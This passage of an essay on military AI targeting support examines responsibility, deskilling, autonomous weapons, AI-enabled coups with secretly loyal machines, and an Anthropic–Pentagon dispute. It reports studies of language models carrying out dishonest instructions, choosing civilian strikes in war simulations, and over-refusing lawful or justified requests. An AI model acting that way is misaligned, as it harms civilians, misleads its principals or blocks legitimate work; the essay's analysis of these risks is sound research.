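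The experiment is limited as evidence about targeting because it was a pilot, the people at risk were fellow soldiers rather than civilians, and the recommendation was never wrong by the game's arithmetic. The same team's main experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), dealt with the last problem by giving cadets an aggressive AI in one round, a conservative AI in another and no AI in a third. The AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in the hard cases, and the cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than with none. Advice to hold back can therefore reduce the feeling of responsibility too, though an army might accept that if fewer people died.

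In the pilot, the indirect measure, based on time estimates, suggested a weaker sense of agency in the hard cases than in the easy ones, but in the main experiment it suggested a stronger one. Until someone explains this reversal, what the cadets said about their responsibility seems a better guide than their estimates of a fraction of a second.

Whether an AI affects feelings of responsibility as a human would therefore seems to depend on its place in the chain. People feel at least as responsible when their subordinate is a machine as when it is a human. A machine adviser reduces this feeling, but probably by less than a human order does. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the pilot study's average ratings were about 92, 86 and 79, a fall of 13 points, while orders from a person cut the rating by 48 points in the 2018 experiment. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were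 different, and the pilot study included no human adviser, who might have had the same effect as the program. In the earlier experiment with a talking robot head, cadets changed their choices about as often for the robot as for a human.

The order to strike the warehouse combines the two influences, because the captain receives a human order based on a machine's ranking. None of these experiments tested that combination. The captain might feel less responsible than with either influence alone, or the ranking might make no difference because the order had already removed most of the captain's sense of responsibility.

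People may use an AI because it relieves them of responsibility. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment on sharing money, in which people who used an AI gave significantly less to the other person. Participants who thought the AI was more responsible for the outcome were more likely to use it. The experiment was only about money, but commanders who expect a strike to trouble them have a similar reason to want a program's recommendation on record.

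### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody deserves enough blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known military argument for such gaps in 2007. If an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully in a way its designers and commander could neither predict nor control, blaming them seems unfair and punishing the machine makes no sense. Devitt's conditions show how a gap might also arise with targeting software. The engineer did not know the program would be used in this town, the commander did not understand its mistake, and the captain had ninety seconds to act.

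Filler argues that any such gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in AI. A commander must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, so using a system that nobody can predict is already a fault. He adds that software can record what information a person saw and what options they rejected, which may make it easier to hold someone to account.

This is a good answer for reckless deployments. If an army fields a program that nobody has tested in towns, somebody made that decision. The answer is less complete for a well-tested program that is wrong once in a hundred times. When one of its errors leads to a strike on a grain store, everyone involved may have acted reasonably. If so, nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a sound shell lands short. Calling this lack of blame a gap makes it sound more mysterious than it is. The example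 of the sleeping Navy captain shows that an institution can still decide in advance who must answer for such accidents, but that decision doesn't establish who is at fault.

A "moral crumple zone" is nearly the reverse of a responsibility gap, because somebody takes too much blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and this protects the rest of the system. Devitt expects the public to punish military operators in this way, while the people who build and maintain the systems face little accountability. She calls the operators "cooked" apples, meaning good soldiers whose institution has put them in a position where they cannot decide well.

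Filler describes how senior leaders can push accountability down the chain by saying that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence. He calls this a "moral car wash". The captain who fired at the warehouse would be easy to blame, because the captain's name is on the strike and the setting that put the building on the list is hidden in a program.

But operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* points out that when an aircraft crashes under autopilot, investigators establish what went wrong, and the pilots are not blamed for a malfunction. They may be at fault if they ignored a signal or used the autopilot when they knew it was unreliable. Investigations ought to work this way, but investigators need the records and the independence to trace a failure to its source. Armies often investigate themselves, and their records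 may not show whether a strike involved AI.

Both problems can make soldiers less willing to use their own judgement. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe the fear that soldiers who can blame their software will take less care. Expecting punishment can also discourage judgement, because a captain who expects to be blamed whatever happens has good reason to choose the option that is easiest to defend afterwards. If the program recommended the strike, that option will usually be to fire, because a captain who overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with.

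### Does moral judgement fade without practice?

Aristotle thought that people learn practical wisdom, or prudence, by exercising it. With practice they get better at seeing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has applied this idea to new technology, and Dobos and colleagues describe how it applies to armies. The argument for moral deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice, has three steps:

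1. People build and keep moral judgement by practising it.
2. Decision support systems take over the decisions on which soldiers would have practised.
3. So soldiers who rely on these systems will gradually lose their moral judgement.

Losing the skill of moral judgement would matter even if the software were usually right. As Dobos and colleagues point out, soldiers will eventually face a situation where the software gives bad guidance or none, and they will need moral judgement again when they leave the army.

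The claim about practice is plausible, but practice may teach little to people who never learn who was in the buildings they approved as targets. The argument also assumes that soldiers already have the skill. Most officers in peacetime have never decided whether to kill anyone, so the danger for many of them is that they will never acquire it.

Whether software deprives officers of practice in moral judgement depends on which part of the work it does. A program that only finds evidence about the warehouse leaves the moral question to the officer. If the program also supplies the verdict, the officer only has to tick a box, and doing that repeatedly is not practice in moral judgement.

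There is better evidence that other skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. It also concerns only the skill of noticing growths on a screen. An analyst who uses AI might similarly get worse at spotting a playground in a satellite image, but the study doesn't show that the analyst would care less about the children.

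Dobos and colleagues cite philosophical works, not measurements of soldiers, to support the military version of the argument. Neither their experiment nor Salatino's followed cadets over time, so neither could show a skill fading. A direct test would need to measure officers' judgement before and after several years of using such software, and do the same for similar officers who worked without it. Of these military studies, Caspar's comparison of senior cadets and privates comes closest to such a test. It suggests that practice in taking responsibility may strengthen the sense of agency, but people can feel that a decision is their own and still decide badly.

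### Tools that soldiers ignore

The deskilling argument also assumes that soldiers will pay attention to the software. Dobos and colleagues, writing in the Australian Army's journal, tested this with 81 cadets, who watched short films as if they were operating a remote gun to protect a patrol. In each film a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels imitating the output of an object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong.

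The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves, perhaps because the instructions had warned that the labels could be inaccurate. They conclude that both optimists and pessimists may have overestimated the influence of such tools.

However, the cadets were unreliable when judging by eye. If the published figures come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper version of one set of films, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera. Accurate labels did not noticeably help. If real soldiers behaved like this, getting them to look at the label would matter more than preventing deskilling.

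The result is hard to generalise, because the labels only named things that the cadets could already see. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, the picture vanished before the robot gave its opinion, and people deferred heavily to the robot. In Salatino's, the program did a calculation for the cadets. Software may change a soldier's judgement most when it supplies something the soldier cannot easily see or work out, such as the ranking of the warehouse. The Australian experiment was also small, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

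### Distance and the people on the screen

In an older version of this worry, critics often say that distance detaches drone crews from the people they kill. Filler replies that long hours of high-definition video often create a kind of intimacy with the target. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drone crews' mental health, lends this some support. Crews who carry out strikes face guilt over killing and anxiety about harming civilians. Preliminary evidence suggests that they have more moral distress and burnout than crews who only watch, though rates of diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder may not differ.

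Distress among remote crews counts against the idea that distance by itself stops people from feeling responsible. It does not prove good judgement, since a crew may feel terrible about a strike and still carry out the next one. Filler is more concerned that remote crews run no risk themselves, because he thinks risk once made soldiers take killing more seriously. That may be true of some soldiers, though fear has also made soldiers shoot too soon.

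The captain at the ground station is thousands of kilometres from the warehouse but can watch people carry bedding inside. A reviewer in the next town who sees only a score of 87 is nearer but knows much less about them. If armies let software analyse the video and send the captain only its conclusion, the captain will lose the view that made the people in the yard hard to ignore.

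## Refusing an order when a machine carries it out

A captain who sees only a program's conclusions can still refuse to strike, though this may rarely happen. If the army replaces the captain with a drone that searches the district for weapons stores and attacks any it finds, nobody at that point in the chain of command can refuse.

To compare the two changes with invented numbers, suppose five people handle a bad strike and each independently has a 10% chance of stopping it. The chance that somebody stops it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If software makes each of them half as likely to object, the chance falls to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If machines that never object replace four of the five, it falls to 10%. Replacing four people therefore lowers the chance by 31 percentage points, compared with 18 for influencing all five. In a real chain the five would not be independent, since each may assume that someone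 earlier has checked.

Some lawyers and philosophers think that replacing a soldier also takes away something that these percentages leave out.

### The man holding up his trousers

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held back partly because a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

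The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this and similar cases in *Just and Unjust Wars*, where he calls them cases of "naked soldiers". Shooting the man would have broken no rule of war, but Walzer thinks that soldiers who hold back in such cases show what it means to recognise another person's right to life.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that a robot can't choose to do otherwise, since it can't put the gun down out of pity for the person it is about to kill. Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, worried that autonomous weapons might use force to the full extent the law allows, killing people whom soldiers would have spared.

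Orwell's freedom not to shoot is wider than the duty to judge orders. The duty concerns whether an order is legitimate, and an order to shoot the running man would have been legitimate. But a soldier uses the same power to hold fire whether he is sparing a lawful target out of pity or refusing an unlawful order. A machine that can't do the first may also be unable to do the second.

### Permission to kill

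Shany and Shereshevsky, who teach law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of Haifa, turn these stories into a legal and moral argument:

1. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them.
2. A human who may attack can therefore hold back, whether out of mercy or on a whim.
3. An autonomous weapon removes this choice if nobody can intervene once it is hunting for targets.
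4. The choice is part of human dignity, both for the person who might fire and for the person who might die.
5. Decision support leaves the choice with a human.

They conclude that an army needs a very strong justification for using such weapons, even if the weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. They concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might still be justified, and that their argument would be weaker against one that could hold back as people do.

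The law of war permits attacks on military targets without requiring them, but national military law can require a soldier to carry them out. A captain who is ordered to strike a real weapons store and refuses out of pity risks a court-martial. The legal freedom to hold back belongs mostly to the commander and to soldiers who are permitted, but not ordered, to fire, like the Rangers under Ramos in Afghanistan.

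Soldiers can also aim wide or report that they lost sight of the target, a freedom that no law gives them. When Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, nobody could have proved that he spared the man on purpose. Armies might be glad to see soldiers lose this freedom, even though it protected that man.

### Is the weapon just an extension of its user?

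One reply to the claim that autonomous weapons remove choice is that a machine can carry out its user's will. A commander who sends a drone to destroy every weapons store in a district has chosen those attacks, much as a gunner chooses where a shell will land, even though neither weapon can reconsider the attack. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that it isn't obvious what separates a soldier's decision from the decisions of the people who programmed and launched the weapon.

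The difference seems to lie in what the user knows at launch. A gunner fires at a particular place and the shell lands soon afterwards, but a drone that searches for a day may kill people the commander never had in mind, in circumstances nobody foresaw. Orwell could have resolved beforehand to shoot every enemy he saw and still changed his mind when he saw the man holding up his trousers. So the reply works well for a drone that steers itself to a warehouse somebody has picked, but badly for one that searches for warehouses itself.

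### Humans also choose atrocities

A soldier who is free to hold fire is also free to shoot people who should be spared. At My Lai, Thompson used that freedom to rescue villagers while Calley murdered others. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that anyone who cites soldiers' compassion as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons must also count the times soldiers lack it and deliberately kill civilians.

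Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a thousand attacks soldiers would spare 20 enemy fighters out of mercy and kill 30 civilians through anger or error, while a machine would spare no fighters and kill ten civilians. The total number of deaths would be the same, but the machine would kill 20 more fighters and 20 fewer civilians. Most people would prefer the machine's record, because civilians have a stronger claim not to be killed. If soldiers spared 200 fighters instead, the answer would be less clear. Nobody seems to have measured how often soldiers hold back, and Walzer's handful of stories is too small a sample to estimate a rate.

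Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this comparison by valuing the choice itself rather than its results. They think that soldiers who can step outside the logic of war keep some of their humanity, and that the people they aim at can at least hope. That is a reason to prefer a human, but a weak one if the human would kill many more civilians. The families beside the warehouse would probably want whichever attacker was less likely to kill them. Shany and Shereshevsky's first concession allows for this, though they don't say how much better the machine would have to be.

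### Is a formal power to refuse enough?

Shany and Shereshevsky give two reasons for treating decision support differently. First, people who defer to a program presumably think it is better than they are at judging whether a target is lawful. Mercy is a separate question, so an officer who accepts a program's classification of a man as a fighter can still spare him. Second, their argument depends on the "formal ability to choose", not on freedom from pressure. Soldiers have always faced pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible for their crimes.

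The point about mercy is good, and the experiments on automation bias don't refute it, since they mostly tested whether people could be persuaded to change a factual judgement. But Orwell spared the man because he saw him. Some Israeli officers who worked with Lavender described having a name, a score and 20 seconds to decide. An officer in that position has the formal power to refuse, but sees nothing on the screen that could prompt mercy.

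Criminal law is also weaker support than it looks, because courts don't find soldiers guilty just because they could have refused an order, but also consider what they knew.

The kind of choice probably matters too, although Shany and Shereshevsky say that even a whim would count because it leaves the outcome open. If an autonomous weapon spared one target in a hundred at random, its targets could hope to live and nobody could say beforehand who would die, yet hardly anyone would think the weapon had made war more humane. Orwell's story is moving because one man looked at another and responded to him. To do that, a soldier must be able to see the person and have time to look, as well as the power to refuse.

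The same problem affects human control "on the loop", which Shany and Shereshevsky accept as meaningful. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing, but someone supervising an autonomous gun would have had to stop it before it fired.

Part of their argument also applies to decision-support software. They fear that autonomous weapons could lead armies to stop using force selectively and instead use all the force the law permits, against every legitimate target. They acknowledge in a footnote that target-finding software carries a similar risk of escalation. An army that works through a list as long as Lavender's has largely stopped choosing whom to spare, even if an officer approves each name.

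So decision support can take away most of what they want to protect, but this loss is easier to reverse. An army can restore a rushed reviewer's choice by showing them the video and giving them more time to watch it. If a drone has replaced a captain, the army can restore that choice only by putting a person back in the position.

### Why rulers have needed soldiers who could refuse

Refusal can also protect a country from its own leaders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought. Until now, anyone trying to seize or keep power illegally has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group can manage without them. The danger is greatest if the machines are loyal to one leader, either openly or because somebody has secretly built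 in that loyalty.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. The plotters might not have needed Alpha's consent if they had commanded a force of obedient machines.

Even if a machine is as likely as a soldier to refuse an order, a force of machines can be more likely to obey as a whole. Suppose a ruler orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. Almost certainly, about 1,000 will refuse. If 10,000 drones instead run copies of one program with the same 10% chance of refusing, and the copies all respond alike, there is a 90% chance that every drone fires. Soldiers' decisions are not fully independent either, because soldiers copy one another, but this can help the crowd, since a few refusals may spread.

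Human refusal is an unreliable protection. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The authorities removed him and later imprisoned him, and his army took part in the crackdown under other officers. Soldiers have also carried out many coups. A machine that obeyed only lawful commanders could make it harder for a general to stage one.

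The argument also applies more to future armies than to today's. The drones in Ukraine still need people to launch them, repair them and usually choose their targets, and those people could refuse. But a ruler who wanted to attack a crowd would need to persuade fewer drone crew members than riflemen, and a mechanic who never sees the crowd may be easier to persuade.

The coup argument complicates Huntington's case against letting officers overrule elected leaders. It concerns leaders who have stopped obeying the constitution that gave them authority, and in that situation the country needs officers to have a veto. Machines that obey whoever controls them would serve an elected government and the people who overthrew it equally well.

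### Who follows a dishonest instruction?

The coup argument assumes that machines will do what people would not. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of this assumption. People delegated tasks in which cheating could earn money. Some wrote instructions for a human agent and others for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

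Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although people did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the particular task made the machines less likely to follow these instructions, but usually did not stop them altogether.

People also asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do, for example by setting it a general goal. This result may matter more for commanders. A commander might hesitate to order a strike on a building full of families but feel comfortable telling a system to put speed first. A human subordinate may ask what the commander is willing to risk for that speed, and the commander would then have to state that risk openly.

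Köbis's experiments tested cheating for money, which is very different from killing, and developers have changed their models since then. No officer supervised the human agents either, and most people obeyed a professor or a robot in Grzyb, Maj and Doliński's experiment. Köbis's results therefore support the claim that machines are more compliant than unsupervised people, but they are weaker evidence about soldiers in a chain of command, who may be nearly as obedient as the machines.

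### Weapons that say no

If machines obey too readily, engineers could build ones that refuse, though only in the sense that their programs block a command. On Aquinas's account, such a machine has no more prudence than a lock, and Pope Leo denies that artificial systems can make moral judgements. It could still prevent an order from being carried out.

*The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) proposes "robot rules of engagement" for future machines that give, receive and check orders. Several independent systems would each make one determination about an order. Together they would keep verifying the target and reassessing whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate, and they would check for signs that the human was acting from revenge or self-preservation. The machine would reject unlawful orders, as well as lawful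 ones that showed human error. Grimal and Pollard argue that commanders' legal duty to take precautions will require them to use such machines and respect their refusals.

Grimal and Pollard compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot who has pointed the nose too high. The comparison is fair to both sides. Such systems are so useful that transport aircraft must have them, but Grimal and Pollard also mention one whose malfunction led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet in 2019.

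Letting a weapon refuse orders seems to conflict with its commander's full control over it. Most of this conflict disappears if the machine may refuse an order to attack but never an order to stop, because the commander can then always prevent it from using violence. Some conflict remains, because the commander cannot always make it attack. A ship's defences could wrongly refuse to fire and leave the crew to be killed, and an enemy who learned the rules could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck to protect it. Vitoria's fear that doubtful soldiers would betray their country to its enemies also applies to machines that refuse orders when the facts are uncertain.

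The machine needs to check what the building is. Looking for bad motives in the commander seems a mistake, because someone who hates the enemy can still be right to destroy an arms dump, and even a calm commander can be wrong about a grain store.

A machine can refuse an unlawful order only if it has good information. If a weapon relies on the same database that lists the grain store as an arms dump, it will classify the order as lawful and carry it out. A machine able to refuse could stop an order like the one at Kafr Qasim, which was unlawful as worded. It would have stopped the strike on the school at Minab only if it had a newer picture or the analyst's note from 2019.

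### What language models refuse

The "law-following AI" proposal is that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. Legislatures and treaties would supply the standard, an attraction that Grimal and Pollard's search for motives lacks. Part of the proposal already seems feasible. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests that plainly violated the law of war, two for each of the 161 customary rules identified by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One was for a way to disguise fighters as civilians. The eight language models tested refused between 88.8% and 100% of the requests.

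The models were much worse at giving reasons for refusing. One refused 99% of the requests but gave an explanation in only 8% of cases, while another gave one in 80%. A general instruction to mention the relevant law improved the explanations of all eight models. Explanations matter in a chain of command because an officer who learns why a program refused can correct the order or the program.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) treats these results as encouraging but fragile. The requests were overt, and each model answered only once. The models might not refuse as reliably in a long exchange, when a user disguises the purpose of a request, or when they carry out a task largely on their own.

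*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested something closer to that last case. In each of 90 simulated crises, a single language model ran all six imaginary nations, choosing up to three actions per nation in each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to air strikes, and five were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

All three models chose some civilian strikes. Llama 3.1 did so in about two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Llama averaged 3.47 per run, out of as many as 252 actions. But an officer who ordered an attack on a refugee camp even once in a hundred decisions would be removed.

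GPT-4o, which was in both studies, refused 318 of Mavi and colleagues' 322 requests, but in Drinkall's simulation it attacked civilian targets in one run out of three without being ordered to. The simulation had it choose from a menu that included war crimes, and such choices in a game may not predict what a model would do with real weapons. The models are also old by now. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge a machine by how it responds to requests whose wording makes their illegality obvious.

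Models also refuse things they shouldn't. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found that some models refused to answer lawful questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words like "engage" and "hostile intent". The test counts every refusal as a failure. That is reasonable for lawful questions, but it would be a poor way to grade a subordinate.

Models can also make the opposite error and refuse when they should help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In most cases they engaged with the reason the rule should not apply, but still declined to help. If Aquinas's guards asked such a model to help them open the city gates to their own fleeing defenders, it might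 recognise the emergency and still recommend keeping the gates shut. A refusal therefore does not prove that a machine has weighed anything, because it may be obeying a rule that someone else wrote.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for a military AI company, regard refusals of legitimate military questions as a defect. Their paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, shows that a model's owner can remove most of them. They have a point about soldiers who need to understand a terrorist's methods to defend against them. But the owner can probably also remove refusals that are worth keeping, and a ruler planning a coup would have a strong reason to try.

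### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who decides what a military AI may refuse reached the American courts in 2026. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that the US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude in classified systems. Anthropic's terms restricted its use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to remove those restrictions, and it refused. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which ended its military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology for military work.

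Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements about AI. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

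The government argued that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by its maker, Anthropic, and that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. It dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after delivery. The majority in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges also cited occasions when the model had supposedly refused tasks the government requested, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

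Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says that the secretary did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its view that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

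The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

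The legal question is whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier in this way, so a ruling for either side wouldn't settle what a military AI ought to refuse. The dispute also mixes two kinds of refusal. Anthropic's managers, who could state and defend their reasons, refused to change the terms of use. The model's alleged refusals were the behaviour of a product, which a commander can't argue with or relieve of duty.

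The Pentagon's position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a commander has good reason to worry about a tool whose maker might change what it will do. Huntington's objection about standing applies here to a company instead of an officer. If a firm can forbid the use of its tools in autonomous weapons, different managers could also forbid their use in defending an ally they disliked.

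But a government that accepts no limits except its own would also be free to remove any refusal that got in its way. If courts treat a model's past refusals as evidence of a security risk, companies that want military contracts will have a reason to sell models that never refuse. Such models are the danger described in the coup argument. The restriction on autonomous weapons was also meant to keep a person in a position to hold back, a purpose Shany and Shereshevsky would recognise.

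Soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders comes from law that neither they nor their commanders wrote. Legislators could likewise write the rules for when military machines refuse orders, and both the company and the Pentagon might then have to accept some rules they dislike.

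## Independent judgement and the institutions that could protect it

Even if legislators decide what military machines may refuse, people will still review targets, approve strikes and fire weapons. Whether they can judge an order depends heavily on conditions that others set, such as how many files a reviewer receives in an hour.

Independent deliberation is judgement that subordinates form from their own view of the evidence and reasons, with a real option to object. It has five conditions:

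- Evidence: they can see what supports the order and what counts against it, including something besides the recommendation itself.
- Time: they have long enough to read the evidence and ask a question about it.
- Competence: they know the work well enough to notice a mistake.
- Standing: somebody with the power to stop the strike has to answer their objection.
- Protection: an honest objection does not ruin their career, even if it turns out to be wrong.

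If one of the five conditions is missing, the other four may not be enough. An analyst with a full file and an hour to read it may still approve a doubtful target if the last analyst who objected was moved to a menial job in a depot. Little published research seems to test the measures below in a working targeting staff, so most of the support for them is indirect.

### Orders that give reasons

Besides coordinates and a line of description, the order the captain receives could explain why the commander wants the building destroyed, give the date of the newest evidence and mark which parts a program wrote, so that the captain would know what to ask. One line might read: "Weapons store, 90% (program's estimate, no independent check), newest image 14 months old."

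The score is also uncertain. Suppose engineers tested the program on 40 buildings in similar towns and it was right about 36 of them, or 90%. The true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests giving decision-makers a range, because its width shows how much anyone knows. She also warns that people dislike ambiguity and may delay when they see it. In the warehouse case, some delay may be appropriate.

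The evidence that such wording changes behaviour is mixed. Carpenter and Santoso's survey suggests that what soldiers have just read affects how they respond to an order. But the Australian cadets seem to have ignored the AI labels on the films they watched. If software drafts part of every order, soldiers may learn to ignore a "machine-made" mark too. Marking what a person has checked would be more useful, since somebody would have to vouch for it.

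Giving reasons also puts secrets at risk. An enemy who captures an order that mentions an intercepted call could learn which phone to throw away. Staff can usually leave out the source and keep the date and type of evidence.

### Judging before the score appears

A reviewer could read the file, write down what they think the building is and how sure they are, and only then see the program's score. This keeps the reviewer's errors separate from the program's. In the earlier calculation of disagreements, the weaker judge was worth having because of this separation.

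Recording a judgement first is not enough. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, people answered before the robot did and still reversed more than half their answers when it disagreed. The software therefore has to keep the first answer and send every disagreement to another person, even if the reviewer has since switched to the program's answer.

A reviewer who sees only buildings that the program has nominated already knows that the program chose each one. The staff could fix this by mixing in buildings that the program passed over. If these made up eight of a reviewer's forty files, they would take up a fifth of the reviewing time.

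### A second source of evidence

A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, so at Minab it would have had to come from outside the main targeting database.

American forces had specialists for this work. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how civilian-harm experts watch people going in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school. The Pentagon also planned to use red teams, groups that argue against the planners' view, to prevent mistaken identification. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Army reopened a school for red teams and held the first course in autumn 2023.

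This mostly takes drone time and people. A drone that watches the warehouse all night cannot watch a road, and the enemy may notice it.

### A limit on files

If the software gave each reviewer no more than forty files in a 12-hour shift, it would preserve the eighteen minutes per file from the earlier example. Reviewing a thousand files in a shift would then take 25 reviewers, a small staff by the standards of an air campaign.

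Limiting the number of target files works better than setting a minimum review time for each. A timer only makes people wait with the file open, whereas a limit forces the commander to choose which targets matter most. A limit does not guarantee careful reading, because staff could still rush the files and spend the rest of the shift on other work.

No experiment supports the figure of forty, but the principle behind it is widely shared. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) say that a system that leaves people too little time to decide is like a self-driving car that suddenly hands a dangerous situation back to its driver.

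### Practice without the program

Reviewers could spend one day a month working without rankings, just as pilots practise flying by hand. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to think they would otherwise become worse at noticing details, though nobody has shown that a monthly exercise would prevent this. The army would get somewhat less work done on those days.

Practice in handling uncertainty may make up for part of that loss. Devitt cites research which found that people who had trained on uncertain information without time pressure later made faster decisions when time was short.

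Training with AI can teach officers to tailor their decisions to the program instead of using their own judgement. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes "Major Plato", a simulation based on a large language model that officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service used for a semester. The cadets gave orders in difficult situations, and the program generated consequences, counterarguments and subordinates who were sometimes helpful and sometimes only seemed to be. Many cadets worked out what the system seemed to reward. They were quick to use words like "proportionality" where they did not fit, and kept choosing safe options that made little military sense.

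Others gave fuller reasons as the semester went on, and several referred to the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. The study had no comparison group and relied partly on instructors' impressions, so it can't show how common either result is. Its advice is still sensible: instructors should mark the cadets' reasons, whether or not the AI agreed with the decision, and a human should lead the discussion afterwards.

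### Second signatures, outside lawyers and logs

The American military does not let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone. An army could likewise require two people to approve each target. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the bad targets. If they work independently, both will miss only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). But if the second sees the first's signature, reads the file properly only a quarter of the time and otherwise just signs, about 44% will get through (0.5 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5)), little better than the 50% with one reviewer. The second person should therefore not see the first reviewer's decision or report to that reviewer.

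A judge advocate who works inside the command knows the operation well but may find it hard to keep saying no to the same colleagues. A lawyer who reports to someone outside the command can object more freely but knows less about the operation, and planners may stop raising awkward questions early, when a plan is easiest to change. An army could keep the inside lawyer for daily advice and have an outside lawyer decide disputes and examine a random sample of files.

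Outsiders also need a place in the procedure, or planners can leave them out, as they reportedly did with Centcom's civilian-harm team before the Iran war.

Logs can support both standing and protection. A useful log would record the reviewer's first answer, any objection, and the name and reasons of whoever overruled it. Commanders are more likely to have a reason if they must write it down. The log also makes it harder to claim later that nobody raised a doubt, and so harder to shift blame onto the captain. Devitt notes that Australia's system of control for autonomous weapons already requires an auditable record of decisions. But people who know that investigators will read their words may write with that in mind, or keep their doubts to themselves.

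### Major Pfaff's conscience

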